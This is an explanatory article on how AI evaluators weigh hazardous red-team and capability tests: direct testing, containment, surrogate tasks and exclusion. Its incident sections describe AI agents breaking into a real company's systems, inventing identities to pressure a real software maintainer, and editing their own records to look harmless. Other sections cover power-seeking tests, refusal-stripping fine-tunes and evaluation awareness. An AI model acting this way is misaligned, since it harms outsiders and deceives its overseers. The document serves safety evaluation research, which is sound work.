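# Hazardous tests in AI red-teaming: when to run, replace or exclude them

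## What makes a test of an AI system hazardous

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a hacking exercise against a made-up company whose name happened to match a real website's domain name. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the model's machine was connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real company's systems. Anthropic describes the incident in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

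Red-teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system do something wrong in order to find its weaknesses. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, compares it to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If they get in, the bank has found a weakness, and if they fail, that is some evidence that the defences work. The bank must first decide what kind of burglar to test against. Testers need lockpicks and rope to imitate someone who sneaks in, but personnel files to imitate someone who talks an employee into opening the vault. Testing with the wrong equipment may give the bank false confidence. AI red teams make the same decision when they write a threat model, which describes the system, its likely weaknesses and the situations in which those weaknesses would matter, including the people involved. The threat model also determines which tests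 are allowed, so the team makes much of its decision about danger before anyone types a prompt.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as how much of a network attack it can carry out, regardless of what it would normally agree to do. In practice, capability evaluation and red-teaming overlap. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes red-teaming as experts spending time with a model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards. It separately lists "human uplift" evaluations, which measure how much a model would help a bad actor with a real harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The distinction matters for hazard because red-team exercises usually stop once the harmful text appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, so they don't show whether a person could do anything with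 it. To find out, an evaluator has to move closer to the harmful act itself.

A probe is a single test input, task or scenario. Most probes are harmless. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot for legal advice and check whether the advice is false. A probe is hazardous if running it could cause real harm or produce dangerous knowledge or a dangerous model.

### Agents, and why evaluators take the safeguards off

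A chatbot without tools can return nothing worse than text during a test, but an agent can also take actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines agents as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on their own. The tools may let the model run programs, browse the web or log in to accounts. A single cyber evaluation can combine an open-ended goal, tools, a way to search and realistic targets. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review that draws on public accounts of recent incidents, concludes that the test environment is therefore part of the threat model rather than neutral apparatus. Australian government guidance of November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, defines "higher-risk testing" similarly. Its definition covers tests in which a model can execute code or has tools, credentials or network access, as well as tests in which evaluators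 have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards.

The last condition sounds perverse, since it means removing the protections from a system suspected of being dangerous. Developers protect a released model mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block misuse. Evaluators often switch off the classifiers, and sometimes they use a "helpful-only" version that also lacks the safety training. In the name-collision case, Anthropic had left off the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the safety training. In July 2026, AISI tested several models with developers' classifiers disabled and internet access open, and its *Incident Report* (2026) calls these configuration choices common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)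 likewise notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been testing without the safeguards they ship to the public.

A refusal is weak evidence about ability. A model that declines to plan an attack may be unable to plan one, or it may be able to but trained not to. The difference matters once someone gets past the refusal. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a story from The New York Times. A developer deciding how strong its safeguards should be therefore wants to know what the model could do without them.

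Anthropic gives this as its own reason for testing without safeguards, but says such testing is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It also believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins. If so, testing without them made the measurement informative but also allowed the harm, so better engineering could not simply remove all of the danger.

### Five kinds of test hazard

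Test hazard is the expected harm from running a test, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its size and adding the results. The harms fall into five kinds.

- Action on outside systems or people: during AISI's July test, an agent invented identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.
- Dangerous output: AISI's red team got a chatbot to produce instructions for making a biological weapon.
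- A finding that helps misusers: The New York Times, reporting on that session, withheld the chatbot's name for safety reasons.
- A model made more dangerous for the test: a thief who stole a helpful-only copy would get the model's abilities without its trained refusals.
- Harm to testers or participants: volunteers may spend hours provoking abusive or disturbing replies and then have to read them closely enough to rate them.

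Sorting them this way is useful mainly because each kind needs different safeguards. Cutting the network connection greatly reduces the risk that an AI system will act on the outside world. Such action includes more than hacking. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. Their examples, as relayed by National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), include using physical machinery, messaging outsiders and making payments without authorisation. Unlike the computer system attacked in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, the AI system is the source of the harm in these cases.

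Disconnecting the test machine from the network does much less to contain dangerous output, which is knowledge that the model supplies, such as weapon instructions. Anyone who reads the instructions could still use them, so the remaining protection is control over who sees the transcripts. Disconnection does nothing to contain a dangerous finding, because evaluators remember and publish what they learn. Such a finding is knowledge about the model, such as that a certain system will answer if someone pushes hard enough. Both are information hazards, meaning risks that arise when true information reaches someone who could do harm with it, but evaluators can manage the finding by choosing its audience. AISI gives its results to the companies concerned, which then try to repair the fault, but the same results could help an attacker exploit it.

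When a test involves making a model more dangerous, the hazard continues after the test for as long as a copy of the model exists. Secure storage and deletion therefore matter at least as much as what happens during the run.

Harm to testers is the least dramatic of the five hazards and easy to overlook. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reproduces instructions that organisers have given to human red-teamers. One set targets stereotypes about *jibangdae*, Korea's provincial universities, and tells testers to make the AI say something harmful, keep the conversation going over several turns and judge how harmful each answer is. The paper's risk areas also include self-harm. These instructions show what testers are exposed to, but not how much it harms them. Uplift studies raise a more acute concern, because a participant who practises part of a dangerous task could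 be injured or could leave with a new skill.

A single test can have several of these hazards at once. The biological-weapon session produced a dangerous text, revealed a dangerous fact about a product, and required several people to read the text.

### Four choices

An evaluator can run a hazardous test directly, run it under containment, replace it with a surrogate, or exclude it. Under each option, the evaluator would deal quite differently with a question such as whether a model can help an intruder break into a company's network.

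A direct test examines the dangerous task itself, under conditions close to real use or real attack. AISI's July evaluation came close to this. It tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack skills, and each agent had to solve a multi-step security challenge on its own. AISI gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because they needed to download tools. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but not from systems outside AISI. The result of a direct test needs little interpretation, because an agent that gets through the network with an intruder's equipment can probably help an intruder.

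Containment keeps the task and limits where its effects can go. Dey reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, that Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated systems with no internet access by default, check the security of those systems beforehand and monitor the models throughout. In the routine that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes, operators also list and test every route out of the environment, write down the permitted targets, restrict the agent's credentials and tools to those targets, and keep a way of stopping the run within reach. Telling the model where it may go is not containment. *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. The name-collision case supports that warning, although there the prompt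 itself misled the model. Anthropic's prompt had said that the model had no internet access, so real systems looked like part of the game.

Containment makes a test less realistic, since a real intruder is online. There is disagreement over how much realism to give up. AISI is building finer network controls that it hopes will preserve most of it. An open letter with 499 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asks organisations to start from full disconnection for any model that can find and exploit software flaws. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the request covers both testing and deployment.

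A surrogate test is a safer test that the evaluator runs in place of the direct one to infer what the direct test would have shown. A proxy task is a surrogate that uses a harmless task requiring the same skill. For the intruder question, the evaluator might give the model a small, newly written program with no network attached and ask it to find the planted mistake. If the model cannot find simple mistakes in code, it is unlikely to be much help with the harder parts of a break-in. But a model that finds them all may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, so the evaluator has to justify inferring that ability from the result.

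The line between a surrogate test and a direct test is not sharp. Anthropic's exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The victim was a stand-in, but the skills and tools were real, and the network was too, by mistake. A fictional target makes a test safer only to the extent that the agent cannot reach anything else, even though a range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, as Anthropic notes.

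Exclusion means that the evaluator does not run the probe and puts nothing in its place. The question of whether the model can help an intruder then stays open, and the developer must either assume that it can and restrict access, or assume that it cannot and accept the chance of being wrong. Developers have had to choose precautions without a firm answer even after running tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Exclusion can also be temporary. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of them under tighter containment.

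### What the choice turns on

It makes sense to first ask what decision a test's result could change. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the result before deciding, and it depends on the decision at least as much as on the test. If a developer will restrict its model to a few vetted customers whatever the intruder test shows, the test cannot improve that decision, and even a small hazard is hard to justify. If the choice between a public and a restricted release depends on the result, the same test may be worth a good deal of trouble.

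The next factor is the quality of the surrogate, because a direct test is useful only for what it adds to the safer one. If a proxy task reliably predicts the direct result, there is little reason to run the direct test, but someone must have compared the two to know that the prediction holds. A surrogate that looks artificial may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. Researchers call a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

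The hazard also depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The likelihood is hard to estimate beforehand because an agent's chance of reaching something outside the test depends partly on its capability, which the test is supposed to establish. Estimates from older models become outdated. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations and admits that it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

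*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that a maximally realistic safety test with no precautions could cause the harm it was meant to warn of. The paper nonetheless argues that current tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous if evaluators used harmless goals, environments where damage is difficult, and weak incentives for harmful actions. It was written in March 2026, before Anthropic and AISI reported their incidents. The advice holds up reasonably well after those incidents, because they happened in environments where damage was not difficult, but it depends on the test environment actually being what evaluators think it is.

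Finally, it matters who bears the harm. In CSET's comparison, the bank owns the vault, hires the burglars and pays for the broken lock. But the company that shared its name with Anthropic's fictional target had not agreed to the test and was not going to receive the results. An evaluator who counts only its own losses will therefore run too many tests that could harm others. Skipping a test can also harm outsiders, if a model goes on sale with an ability that a direct test would have revealed.

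## The case for testing AI systems under realistic, dangerous conditions

Evaluators who favour direct tests worry most that a dangerous ability will go unnoticed until the model is on sale. They accept some hazard during the test to avoid a larger one afterwards.

Until August 2026, AISI routinely ran its cyber tests on this basis. AISI describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access so that agents could download tools and have the same access as a capable attacker. Developers let AISI switch off their classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, and it did so to measure the most a model could do. AISI gave these reasons in hindsight, after its July test had gone wrong.

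The need for tools is a weaker reason for open internet access than the need to match a real attacker, since an evaluator could supply tools from a local store. Matching an attacker offline is harder, because nobody can list in advance everything a resourceful intruder would look up. AISI now requires teams to justify internet access.

### Four arguments for direct tests

A safe test may miss the danger because it leaves out part of the real task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Each of those tasks tests specific skills in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, so the score could not show how often the model would complete a whole attack. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network. Taking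 it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

Even so, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, and it plans to use simulated networks with working defences. An unrealistic test can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one, so even a developer that suspects its model is harmless has reason to want realistic tests.

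Advocates of direct testing also point out that attackers won't keep to the limits evaluators set for themselves. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. In one test they cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (the program that supplies a model's tools and manages its steps), and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Anyone who had based precautions on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the model.

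The same example also shows the limits of direct testing. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a successful test shows that a model has an ability, but a failed one doesn't show that the model lacks it, because someone may later find a better method. More realistic testing can therefore raise the lower bound on what a model can do, but it can't establish an upper bound.

The reason to switch off safeguards during testing is to find out what a model can do without them, and therefore how strong they need to be. Barnett and Thiergart treat demonstrated ability as the minimum that security measures must guard against. They also think evaluators gain an advantage from working with models that lack safety training, which most attackers can't get. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model, so anyone who tests an unprotected model should also guard it closely.

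Finally, a failure found in a test should do less harm than one found after release. Evaluators can stop a test, study what happened and tell the developer, whereas a public failure may affect many users at once. The difference is largest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. But this argument assumes that the failure stays within the test, and in July 2026 AISI's agents reached real people. It also assumes that testing happens early enough. In a January 2025 post listed on its *Updates*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release, while its developer is still using it internally. A direct test just before release would be too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

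### What three teams made real, and what they held back

Early direct tests of language models were designed to detect the ability to act independently. In 2023 ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as an outside evaluator. Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* describes this ability as gaining resources autonomously and evading human control. The team connected the model to a program that let it run code, use a browser and hand tasks to copies of itself, and told it that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. The model first wrote plans, and the team then checked whether it could carry out the individual steps.

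The code ran on a real cloud server, because a model's description of what it would do is poor evidence that it could do it. The model also hired a real worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and the worker did not know that the client was an AI system. A researcher relayed the messages by hand and could take over if the exchange was likely to upset the worker. To avoid harming other people, the team had the model send fraudulent emails only to staff members playing a role or people who had agreed to participate. For some illegal steps, researchers simply told the model that it had succeeded and watched what it did next.

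Barnes wrote that the systems of the time did not seem capable enough to pose very large risks. ARC Evals explains that people intervened in GPT-4's behaviour during the TaskRabbit episode to explore abilities slightly beyond what it could do, so the episode does not show the model's abilities without help.

The team tightened its rules for a second set of tests, which involved four agents and twelve tasks. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* describes how supervisors had to stop a run if the agent was about to contact someone who had not consented, or to do anything unethical or illegal. The supervisors simulated the other person's replies instead, and approved every browser action. The team cut significant parts of its published report because the details could have helped others build more capable agents.

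Much of that safety case no longer holds. ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023, relied on the agents being too weak to hide their actions from a supervisor, and said that this might change. In AISI's July test, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. Approving actions one at a time has also become less practical because agents can complete longer tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a human programmer about 4 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could complete tasks that take 12 hours. METR still evaluates models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026.

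Developers had usually estimated the danger of releasing an open-weight model by checking how often it refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an attacker can download such a model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it no longer refuses or becomes better at a dangerous task. They therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in these ways before its release in 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

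OpenAI used its own most effective training methods to make an actual dangerous model, with the refusals removed. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' approximate 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Retraining improved hacking much less, where the released model had never refused. None of the models, retrained or not, completed any of the five simulated networks without hints, mostly because they managed their time and tools badly.

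The retrained model scored below o3, a stronger OpenAI model, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same as o3 on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level it calls "High", which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues report that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

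OpenAI tested a dangerous model, but mostly on harmless proxies for difficult steps. It did not release the retrained model and published only an outline of its method, which it judged would give attackers little help. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolding simple, and a better-funded attacker might get further. "Worst-case" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong. But the study is far better evidence than a refusal rate of whether an attacker could easily turn this model into something much worse.

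The third team, from AISI, Oxford and two other universities, made the consequences real by letting participants give money away. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026), participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with an AI system. The study measured giving because earlier work had found that AI's effects on people's attitudes can be uncorrelated with its effects on their behaviour, so questionnaire results might have been misleading.

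Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The fundraisers were a fairly strong comparison, since they came from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the same charity and the study paid them £140 an hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues kept the hazard low by using real but small stakes. Participants could lose at most their £1 bonus, the money went to a legitimate charity, and ethics bodies at Oxford and AISI approved the research. Participants consented to the study but did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system, because knowing could have changed their responses. The team published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because they often contained personal data and partly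 because conversations labelled by persuasiveness could help someone train a more persuasive model. When the team offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, it could no longer detect an effect on giving.

The related experiments on political opinions had slightly more lasting effects. Five to ten months later, people who had talked with an AI system still leaned about 1.9 points out of 100 towards the position it had argued for, down from 12.9 points immediately afterwards. Participants also largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. These harms are small, if they are harms at all, but they affected people outside the research team. The low stakes also limit how far the findings apply, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may be different for votes or large donations.

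### Would attackers run the test anyway?

Defenders of hazardous tests often add that someone less careful will soon try the same thing. Defenders of the 2023 tests made this point, noting that OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 to the public and that users would connect it to the same tools with less supervision. They were largely right about the users. But the author of Auto-GPT, a program for running language models as agents, told ARC Evals that a description of its tests had inspired him. ARC Evals thinks a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, since developers had already built another toolkit, LangChain, independently. That is plausible, but the tests may still have caused such a project to appear sooner.

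The argument also depends on what attackers can access. If OpenAI was going to release GPT-4 whatever the tests found, the tests could help people prepare but could not keep the model from attackers. If a bad result could have stopped the release, attackers might never have got access. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain after release, and weaker for a model that the public can reach only through classifiers. An evaluator who switches off the classifiers is doing something most attackers can't yet do, and has to justify it by the need to choose adequate safeguards.

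If attackers will get access to a model, defenders have good reason to want results from dangerous tests, but not every evaluator has to run them. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss itself, and METR (2025) reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations. This kind of outside review doesn't require a second dangerous model, but it is less independent than a separate test. OpenAI limited METR's review to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days.

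The argument also does not establish how large a test should be. One success is enough to show that an ability exists, and Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in three of AISI's ten attempts. AISI's July evaluation used 122 attempts because it compared seven models on two ranges. The comparison may well have been useful, but the existence of attackers does not explain why it needed that many attempts with an open internet connection.

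Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, suggest judging a test by the information it yields per unit of risk. They want evaluators to ask whether a safer test could provide enough information, and to learn what they can from cooperative models before testing adversarial ones. But they accept that testing an adversarial model can be worth the risk, provided containment is guaranteed, the model can't learn to deceive from the test, and the results stay private.

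## The case for replacing hazardous tests with surrogates

To test directly whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator would have to let someone try to make one. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider these tests dangerous and argue that developers should instead use safe proxy tasks, such as basic questions about developing biological weapons.

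The case for surrogates is hard to dispute when the hazard is a weapon. A successful direct test would leave behind a pathogen and a person who knew how to make it. The developer could have learned nearly as much by watching the same person do equally difficult work with harmless materials. Surrogates also allow larger and more open tests, because evaluators can recruit untrained volunteers, let them make mistakes and publish the procedure, none of which would be responsible with a real pathogen.

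Clymer and colleagues present proxy tasks as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The tasks support an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. The developer names an unacceptable outcome, works out a strategy that could lead to it, and designs a task that any system capable of the strategy should be able to do. In one example, the outcome is an AI system gaining destructive power on its own, and the strategy is to earn money and copy itself across the internet. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. This task is far easier than the strategy, so a system that cannot open an account is unlikely to be able to run a profitable business.

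### Building a surrogate

The builder of a surrogate first maps the attacker's path to the harm and looks for the steps where most attackers would get stuck. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the obstacle for an untrained person attempting biology is often skill rather than knowledge. OpenAI (2024) made a similar point when it announced a joint evaluation with their employer, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Writing down that a sample needs a certain measurement is much easier than performing that measurement correctly on a real sample. A surrogate for this path therefore has to involve laboratory work, because a written plan would skip the step that stops most people.

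The builder then removes the harmful element. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten of the laboratory's employees, who had no experience of laboratory biology, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The task takes about three days and involves procedures that a malicious actor might also need. Five participants could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Because the participants are beginners, the procedure has to stay safe when they make mistakes. Romero-Severson and colleagues would reject a procedure whose harmless ingredients become hazardous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

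Making a surrogate as difficult as the hazardous task is harder than making it safe. If most people can finish the task without AI, the test cannot detect any help that AI gives. On the first attempt, one of the five internet-only participants completed all three days, compared with three of the five who had o1. Those groups are too small to establish an effect, and experts helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy for people without AI, and suggested making such tasks harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. Those changes would make AI's help easier to detect but might make the test less like a real attack, because working out which label is wrong is a different skill from carrying out a dangerous procedure.

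The equipment also has to match what the imagined attacker would have. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A test with only written questions might have missed that weakness.

Evaluators also need to know how people of known skill perform, or they cannot tell what a score means. Experts' guesses are a poor substitute for measuring this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. When planning the study, they assumed that 18.8% of participants with only the internet would complete the three central tasks, and 40.4% of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. With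 so few successes, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The team had also expected keeping cells alive and growing to be difficult, but 55.3% of the internet-only group managed it.

The evaluator should fix the threshold for success before testing, so that nobody can move it to suit the result. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group. A developer testing its own model lacks this protection because it always knows which model produced the score.

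Developers should also establish in advance what each result would permit. If the model succeeds, the developer might withhold it, strengthen its safeguards or test further. If the model fails, the developer can claim that the model lacks the skill the task needs, at the level tested. Developers can take some precautions before they have either result. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company putting safeguards in place while it was still investing in laboratory studies with harmless proxy tasks.

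Extending a result from the harmless task to the dangerous one requires further evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring how similar tasks are, and extending a result to less similar tasks only after the proxy has predicted performance on similar ones. The paper's example of a minimum is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means the proxy must account for more than a quarter of the variation in results that the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. That is a low bar for a decision about weapons, but other researchers can check it, unlike an expert's impression that two tasks look alike.

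### Types of surrogate

Evaluators can divide a dangerous task into components and test each one separately, as Hong and colleagues did. ARC Evals did the same for autonomy in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), using a suite of tasks relevant to whether an agent could copy itself and adapt to new challenges. Component tests are well suited to showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that cannot perform one indispensable step cannot complete the whole task. Success on them is weaker evidence of danger. Hong and colleagues' participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so completing all five tasks would not have shown that they could manage such a project unaided.

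Using benign materials in place of dangerous ones can make a test more realistic. Earlier research had used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer, in ways that might get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so nobody knew whether they would still work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used safe proteins instead, so they could test the redesigned versions in a laboratory. A redesigned protein with a similar predicted shape did not necessarily keep its function, and the tools could not reliably preserve function and evade screening at the same time. The paper's revised abstract limits that conclusion to design tools in common use in early 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

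Benign materials also work for testing a model that designs experiments. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes the set-up as a simple molecular biology system, and Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that the company chose a benign system to prevent biosecurity risk. GPT-5 still came up with a new mechanism, so the harmless test revealed an ability that could also matter in dangerous work.

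In cyber tests, the stand-in is usually a simulated network, such as the one Mythos Preview took over. Evaluators can also simulate tools and people, as ARC Evals' supervisors did when they wrote outsiders' replies themselves. This works because evaluators can judge an agent by what it tries to do. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise that scored agents on the full record of their reasoning, tool calls and final output. An agent given a malicious task failed the safety test if it carried out even part of the harmful activity. Under such scoring, a payment tool does not have to move real money, as long as its responses are convincing enough that the agent does not recognise the test.

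A set of written questions is cheap to run but expensive to build. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its developers started from threat models and wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, is close to or is part of the hazardous knowledge. They removed sensitive and export-controlled information, which allowed them to publish the questions openly. This screening probably excluded the most revealing questions.

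WMDP is still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses its chemistry questions but cautions that they measure relevant knowledge rather than the ability to develop or use chemical weapons. The biology questions are now fairly easy for current models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models score between 78% and 86% on them, when guessing would give 25%. Clymer and colleagues' illustrative threshold for a set of bioweapon questions was 50%. If a developer applied that threshold to these questions, all four models would exceed it, and the developer could not use the scores to support an inability argument for any of them.

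Evaluators can also replace the model. In a simple version of this, Mckernon and Shovelain advise learning from cooperative models before testing adversarial ones. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models given a particular fault so that it can be studied. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which examines whether language models can learn to resist a form of training, uses model organisms built around WMDP's biology questions. Researchers can then study the resistance without waiting for a dangerous model to develop it, although a planted fault may behave differently from one that arises in ordinary training.

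Developers make a similar substitution when they use a current, weaker model to predict the dangers of the next one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluators look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it can write complicated programs with hidden backdoors. The method gives a useful warning only if evaluators have enough time to notice the precursor and act before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of that gap.

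### From a risk model to a safety claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could use results on harmless hacking tasks to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument considers only what the model can do, not its safeguards. The tests cover conventional attacks, which resemble past ones. For new kinds of attack, the developer would monitor the model after release and take it offline if necessary.

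The developer starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the system would let this person work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues want developers to examine the easiest attacks at a minimum, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

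The template's proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. A program can score these challenges, and evaluators can vary their difficulty. The developer must show, through expert opinion or experiments, that the challenges are a good indicator of the skill needed to attack real infrastructure.

To set the threshold, evaluators would ideally give the same challenges to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. If the non-experts solved 10% of the challenges and the apprentices 40% (invented numbers), non-experts using the system would have to score below 40% to support the claim that it cannot raise them to an apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues also recommend testing the system as an agent with tools, because an agent might do better than a person typing questions into a chatbot.

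If the scores stay below the threshold, the developer argues that the system cannot bring a non-expert to an apprentice's level in the skills that the attack requires, because non-experts using the system did not reach that level on challenges that represent those skills. Similar results for the other risk models would support the overall claim about conventional attacks.

Each inference depends on an assumption. The developer has to write down that assumption and the ways it could fail, which Goemans and colleagues call "defeaters". For instance, a developer under commercial pressure might choose challenges its model does badly on, and outside reviewers could help with this problem. Another example is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, where national cyber authorities could help.

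Writing the argument down lets a critic identify the inference that fails, though it does not strengthen a weak proxy. Developers were already relying on inability arguments in 2024, often without stating them. Goemans and colleagues do not set a numerical limit for the overall risk, because they think nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

### What a failed proxy task can show

A model that succeeds at a proxy task probably has a skill that the dangerous task requires. A cautious developer can act on that warning even though the model may lack other necessary skills. Failure at the proxy task supports a claim of safety only if the dangerous task requires the skill being tested and if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

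Barnett and Thiergart set out the necessity condition in *Declare and Justify*. If every system that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task, a system that cannot do the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one. A single alternative route to the harm breaks this inference. A system that cannot open a Mechanical Turk account might earn money somewhere else, and an attacker who talks an employee into revealing a password does not need to find a software flaw. The cyber template allows for deceptive messages as a separate risk model, but this helps only with routes the developer has thought of.

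Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the necessity assumption for human misuse if evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might reach the same goal in ways no person would. If they are right, the Mechanical Turk task is a much weaker basis for a safety claim than the hacking challenges, though both look like sensible proxies.

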